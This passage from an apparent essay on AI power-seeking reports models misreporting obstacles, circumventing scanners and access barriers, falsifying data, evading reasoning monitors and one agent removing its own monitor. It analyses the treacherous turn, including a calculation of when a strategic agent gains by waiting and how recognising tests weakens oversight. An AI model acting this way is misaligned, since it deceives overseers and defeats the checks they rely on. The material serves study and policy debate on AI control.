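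Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The new model still has some of the earlier model's faults. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it met when it reports on its work. This may be a milder problem than the one that stopped GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without seeing both models' results on the same tests.

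### The treacherous turn

People found all these faults by noticing something a model did. That would not work against what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the treacherous turn. An agent with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct or confine it, and turns against them once it is strong enough to succeed. Its good record persuades people to give it more freedom, which brings the turn closer.

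In the earlier example, an agent's attempt to gain power has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding today and would have a 90 per cent chance after the next review. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, and failing or being replaced by its developer before the review is worth 0. If *q* is the chance the agent gives itself of passing the review, waiting is worth 0.9*q* and acting now is worth 0.4, so it does better to wait if *q* is above about 44 per cent. A clean record raises *q*, which gives the agent a reason to keep its record clean.

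A developer that often shelves or replaces models lowers *q*, and might push such an agent into acting early, when its odds are worse. This would not work on an agent that expected its successor to share its goals, because the agent could leave the attempt to the successor.

Bostrom pointed out that an agent's behaviour can also change for the worse without any deception. Suppose its final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the agent is not very clever, the best way it can find to do this is useful work. Later it may discover that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, but it was a poor predictor of what the agent would do with more ability.

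### What 500 clean tasks show

A simple calculation shows how much a developer can learn from a clean record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the models the developer's training might produce are benign and never misbehave. Another 5 per cent are impulsive and misbehave in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the stakes. The remaining 5 per cent are strategic and never misbehave when the stakes are low.

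The developer gives the model *n* low-stakes tasks and sees no misbehaviour. An impulsive model has a 0.99ⁿ chance of producing that record, while the other two kinds are certain to. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are now

P(impulsive) = 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ),

P(strategic) = 0.05 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ).

| Clean tasks | Benign | Impulsive | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
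| 100 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 94.7% | 0.03% | 5.3% |
| 5,000 | 94.7% | practically 0 | 5.3% |

After 500 tasks the developer can stop worrying that the model is impulsive. Ruling that out slightly raises the probability that it is strategic, because only strategic and benign models remain. A benign model is still 18 times as likely as a strategic one however long the stage lasts, since both always pass.

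Real faults can be much rarer than one in a hundred, so a short stage may miss them even if the agent hides nothing. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour in about 0.06 per cent of tasks. A model that misbehaved at that rate would have a 73 per cent chance of getting through 500 tasks without a serious fault, and about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 5,000.

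### Catching a patient agent

The starting figure of 5 per cent for strategic models may be too high for present systems, because they often misbehave when it gains them little. The long-horizon model told its user that it was circumventing the scanner, which a model biding its time would be unlikely to do. In OpenAI's test of how models respond to barriers such as access-denied messages, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Little was usually at stake, so a consistently strategic model would have stopped at the barrier.

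This evidence will probably get weaker. Developers train models against the failures they find, so careless misbehaviour should become rarer whether or not any strategic misbehaviour remains. Models' reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The evasion results for GPT-6 Astra come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, so they show that it can evade monitors, not that it is inclined to, though a strategic agent would need that ability.

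Developers can also vary the stakes. Suppose that after the 500 clean tasks, the developer plants 20 opportunities to gain something valuable, and that a strategic agent would have a one-in-five chance of seizing each one it believed was real. If a strategic agent would believe all 20 were real, seeing no misbehaviour lowers the probability that the agent is strategic from 5.3 per cent to 0.06 per cent. The probability falls only to 0.7 per cent if a strategic agent would recognise half of them as tests on average and ignore those, and only to 3.6 per cent if it would recognise nine out of ten.

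Models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

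Tests built from real work are more convincing. To simulate coding work, OpenAI took records of its staff's past coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had Astra produce the next turn while another model imitated the responses of its tools. A judge model comparing simulated turns with the originals picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6 per cent of runs. But most past coding sessions offer little to an agent that behaves well while it waits for a valuable opportunity. A chance to gain lasting power is much harder to find in ordinary records, and one that testers invent is more likely to look like a trap.

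A firm can also raise the stakes in real use, if it does so slowly. Some strategic agents might steal as soon as they could get $1,000, while others would wait for $1 million. By raising its agent's spending limit in small steps, a firm would discover a less patient agent while the most it could steal was still an amount the firm could afford to lose. The method fails if the agent waits until it could steal enough to ruin the firm, so the firm has to keep the limit below that amount until it has some other reason to trust the agent.

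Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, might help identify strategic models. Suppose a test of internal signals flags 80 per cent of strategic models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of benign ones. If a model with 500 clean tasks also passes this test, the probability that it is strategic falls to about 1.2 per cent, even though the model has had no opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI is looking into monitors of this kind as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. Measuring the accuracy of such a test will be hard because researchers would need models they already knew were strategic. They can train some deliberately, but those may differ internally from models that became strategic by accident.

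### Internal deployment is a stage too

A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public gets it, often with access that few customers would give it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A gate that applies only at release does not cover this earlier use and testing, or any model that the company does not release, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

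When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Setting a higher bar for release makes less sense when the worry is the model's own conduct, as it was here, because an agent working inside an AI company may be able to change the code that monitors it or help train its successor. A strategic agent's best opportunity to do harm might come before release.

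OpenAI has begun to treat internal use as a deployment stage with its own conditions. Infobae reported that before OpenAI widened staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems, so its work inside the company can have greater consequences. thezvi gave OpenAI credit for these steps but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

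An internal stage also provides evidence only about the activities it includes. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the long-horizon model while some evaluations went unmonitored, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. Good conduct inside a company also does not reliably predict how a model will behave with customers. OpenAI uses its simulation of internal coding work mainly to estimate risk inside the company, because outside users give the model different tasks.

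Reviews also have to continue after the last stage. In October, OpenAI discovered the Astra agent that had removed its own monitor. By then, Astra had already been through internal evaluations, a restricted trial and its public launch.

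## Does the argument justify the cost of these measures?

Restrictions on AI take money and time and prevent some useful work, and many of the people who bear these burdens think the power-seeking argument is mistaken. If most of the restrictions would be worth having even without that argument, it only needs to justify the rest.

### What would survive if the argument failed

Suppose someone proved tomorrow that AI agents would never seek power in a dangerous way. Developers would still have to deal with criminals, thieves and agents that misread their instructions, so they would keep many of the measures:

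| Measure | Grounds that don't depend on power-seeking | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models on isolated computers | Theft, hijacked agents, ordinary accidents | Yes |
| Gates on releasing hacking or biological skills | Criminals and terrorists | Yes |
| Releasing a model in phases | Misuse and ordinary defects | Yes |
| Monitoring agents that use tools | Misread instructions, hijacked agents | Mostly |
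| Gates on a developer's own use of a model | Theft, careless agents, dishonest staff | In a weaker form |
| Distrusting a long record of good behaviour | Rare faults, changed conditions | Only slightly |
| Thresholds for instrumental reasoning | Almost none | No |

The first four measures can be justified without a theory about what agents want. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is reason enough to isolate cyber evaluations, whether the agents were seeking power or only a passing score.

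The last three rest mainly on power-seeking. As the Astra gate showed, misuse by customers gives little reason to restrict a developer's own staff. Careless agents are a reason to monitor internal use and keep backups, but a much weaker reason to stop a model from helping to train its successor. A developer needs to heavily discount a model's long clean record only if the model might be waiting for a better opportunity. A model's ability to get around oversight matters little unless the model might use it.

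The argument therefore has to justify these three measures, along with any extra strictness in the others.

### Precaution at a modest probability

Defenders of restrictions don't have to show that a disaster is likely. Let P be the probability that power-seeking agents do serious harm if nobody takes a certain measure, H the size of that harm, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the measure costs C, it is worth taking when

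P × H × *r* > C.

Suppose the measure costs $20 billion in delayed products. The first three rows below use Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for high-impact power-seeking. The other figures are invented.

| Probability (P) | Harm (H) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Expected saving | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 trillion | 50% | $25 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $1 trillion | 20% | $10 billion | No |
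| 0.5% | $1 trillion | 50% | $2.5 billion | No |
| 0.5% | $100 trillion | 50% | $250 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | $100 trillion | 1% | $5 billion | No |

In the fourth row, a chance of one in 200 is enough to justify the measure because the harm is so great. Someone can therefore favour precaution while thinking that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is probably false. But a measure that barely works isn't worth its cost even against an enormous harm, as the last row shows. Nobody has measured P or *r*, and different reasonable guesses at either can change whether a measure is justified.

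Some people put practically no limit on H, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The formula then stops being useful, because with H large enough, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would justify almost any restriction, and an equally small chance that the restriction itself leads to catastrophe would justify abandoning it.

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk from AI should be strong enough to justify the political attention it receives, which has included a 2023 international summit in Britain and a bill passed by California's legislature. He considers the argument from power-seeking one of only two central arguments for this risk. If it is weak, he adds, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve that attention and money more.

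The support a measure needs should depend on how burdensome it is and how hard it is to reverse. A government that wants to delay a technology that might cure diseases should have better grounds than a story that nobody has refuted. That standard is too strict for measures that take little effort. Deleting leftover access keys is easy, so a small chance that an agent will misuse them is enough to justify it. Thorstad's criticisms show that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they do not show that it is very improbable.

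### What restrictions cost

These measures can delay the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any long delay. How much a restriction delays depends on what it restricts. A gate on hacking skills needn't hold up medical research, except where its safeguards interrupt legitimate work, but stopping the training of a new model delays everything that model would have done.

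Restrictions can also concentrate power in the people who hold the restricted systems, and people, too, find power useful for almost any goal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would still have those capabilities. If its best model could find security flaws in computers that no other model could find, the company and any government it chose to help would have an advantage over everyone else.

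Limits on a developer's own use of its models reduce the concentration of power that release gates create. These limits depend more on the power-seeking argument than release gates do, so someone who rejected the argument and kept only the release gates would be left with the measures that concentrate power most.

Companies may also use safety rules against competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of this. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, relays his claim that Anthropic is lobbying for rules that would apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks complains that a start-up adapting a freely available model trained with 10²⁵ calculations would presumably face the full set of rules.

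His account of Anthropic's lobbying is an opponent's, but one can judge such a threshold without knowing anyone's motives. If models well below the frontier can't get past ordinary barriers, the inability argument already applies to them, and fear of power-seeking gives little reason to burden the firms that use them.

Third, a measure can help rivals get ahead, which can make it counterproductive. Suppose a careful company has a 70 per cent chance of being the first to build a dangerous model, and a careless rival has a 30 per cent chance. The careful company's model would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's would have a 6 per cent chance. If only the first such model matters, the total risk is 3.2 per cent. Now suppose the careful company delays long enough to halve its model's risk to 1 per cent, but the delay doubles the rival's chance of being first to 60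 per cent. The total risk rises to 4 per cent, so *r* is negative.

### How long can a gate hold?

The rivals hardest to restrain are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On the index it uses to measure this, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated the lag at about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

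The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

If a company withholds a model because of what criminals could do with it, it can expect someone to release a roughly comparable open model within about half a year. That model's safeguards may be easy to remove, and nobody can recall it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

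Others might take longer to match a sudden advance. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it appeared. The AI Security Institute warned that its own results don't predict whether open-weight models will match jumps like this one. Both organisations compared models that companies had announced or released, and companies may have used those models internally for months beforehand. So open-weight models may be further behind the systems inside AI companies than these figures suggest.

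A four-month lag can still be useful. The institute treats it as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. The value of a release gate then depends on how many weaknesses people fix while it is in place.

A gate on internal use still helps guard against power-seeking after an open-weight model catches up with the developer's older model, because it limits what the developer's newer model can do. But other people can then run agents as capable as the older model without the developer's monitors or barriers. If the developer needed those barriers because it could not verify the older model's goals, people running the open-weight model would have the same difficulty and less protection.

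### The case for coordinated pacing

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead over open-weight models. If everyone slowed down together, no company would have to give up its position.

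Amodei argued for this in September 2026 for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He argued that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

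Amodei did not explain how he arrived at the dates in this forecast of what agents will be able to do. But the forecast requires only a weak assumption about their motives. Agents that want only a passing score could still hijack millions of computers if they thought it would help.

He thought that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have faults worth studying. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment. He proposed three steps:

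1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that others can verify what they promise.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

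In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also proposed a legally required waiting period. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on a Reuters report, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

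Leaders of rival companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, supported the September essay, but the US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The Chinese objection has some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two countries have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on a pace of development.

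Other critics distrust the people who would do the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei's November proposal partly answers Karpf, since it would let regulators block training and release. But Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that the plan includes no way to keep those regulators in check.

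Some think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set a good example. He thinks this encourages rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence along with its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

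Amodei wants an extra year or two, but according to Freedom Bunker he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An agreement among democratic countries could therefore use up the whole lead before providing the time he wants. To avoid this, it would need either China's cooperation or chip restrictions that slowed China by about as much. Slowing the leaders might also slow the developers behind them, to the extent that those developers train on the leaders' outputs, but that effect is too uncertain to rely on.

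The power-seeking argument supports some parts of the proposal much better than others. A wait of two or three months before a new model helps to build its successor would be a fairly small burden on each company if all of them had to wait. It would also give people time to study the model before it does work that could spread hidden faults to later ones. A modest probability of power-seeking is enough to justify that wait. A slowdown of a year or two would be a far larger burden, and the reduction in risk would depend on rivals who may refuse to take part. Justifying it would require the stronger support that Thorstad demands, or other grounds, such as the cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption that Amodei also fears.

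### Alternatives to restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society resilient rather than keeping powerful AI systems in a few hands. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Resilience means absorbing harm and recovering from it, for example by repairing software faster, reporting incidents and spreading defensive tools widely. They argue that restricting access creates single points of failure, since everyone then depends on a few companies and their safeguards. The short lag between restricted models and comparable open ones strengthens their case, because defences keep working after access restrictions fail.

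They also doubt that people would give an AI system important work before it had proved reliable in lesser tasks. This answers the tumour story well, but a patient agent could pass all of those tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait to be given access. Resilience works best when each incident does little enough harm that people can learn and rebuild before the next. A successful bid for lasting power might leave no chance to do so. Resilience is therefore a good complement to containment, but can't replace it if Amodei's forecast is even roughly right.

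A second approach is to make compliance worth more to AI systems. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that capable AI systems should have basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. At present, an agent whose goals conflict with people's can expect them to switch it off or retrain it if they find out, so it has little to lose by acting against them first. If it could earn money and spend it on its own projects, it would have more to lose, and peaceful trade might be better for both sides than conflict. Because the agent's best compliant option would be more valuable, it would need a higher chance of success before acting against people was worthwhile. This approach doesn't require anyone to know what the agent wants, because the agent decides how to spend what it earns.

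But property also gives an agent power. The agent described earlier complies unless its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If it can use its savings to hire help and rent computers that raise its chance from 10 to 40 per cent, the arrangement has given it a reason to try. The agent also loses its reason to trade if people eventually have nothing to offer that it couldn't produce more cheaply or take. Some goals have no natural limit, so no amount of legitimate income would satisfy them.

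In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposed training agents to have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. A coffee robot, for example, might fetch 3 cups if someone switches it off at nine o'clock and 10 if it runs until ten. Blocking the switch takes time, so the robot would fetch one cup fewer. An ordinary robot would still block the switch to get another hour. Thornley's robot would compare only futures of the same length. If it blocked the switch, it would fetch 2 cups instead of 3 if it stopped at nine, and 9 instead of 10 if it stopped at ten. Blocking is worse in both comparisons, so the robot leaves the switch alone but still tries to fetch as much coffee as it can.

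If it worked in practice, this would remove one of Omohundro's drives without making the agent useless. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated grids to behave this way, by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. The main difficulty is getting the preference to last in a much more capable agent and in situations unlike its training, where the key collector and the CoinRun agent went wrong. Even a perfect version would leave other kinds of power-seeking in place, because a second coffee machine would still be useful to a robot while it runs, even if it has no preference about when it stops.
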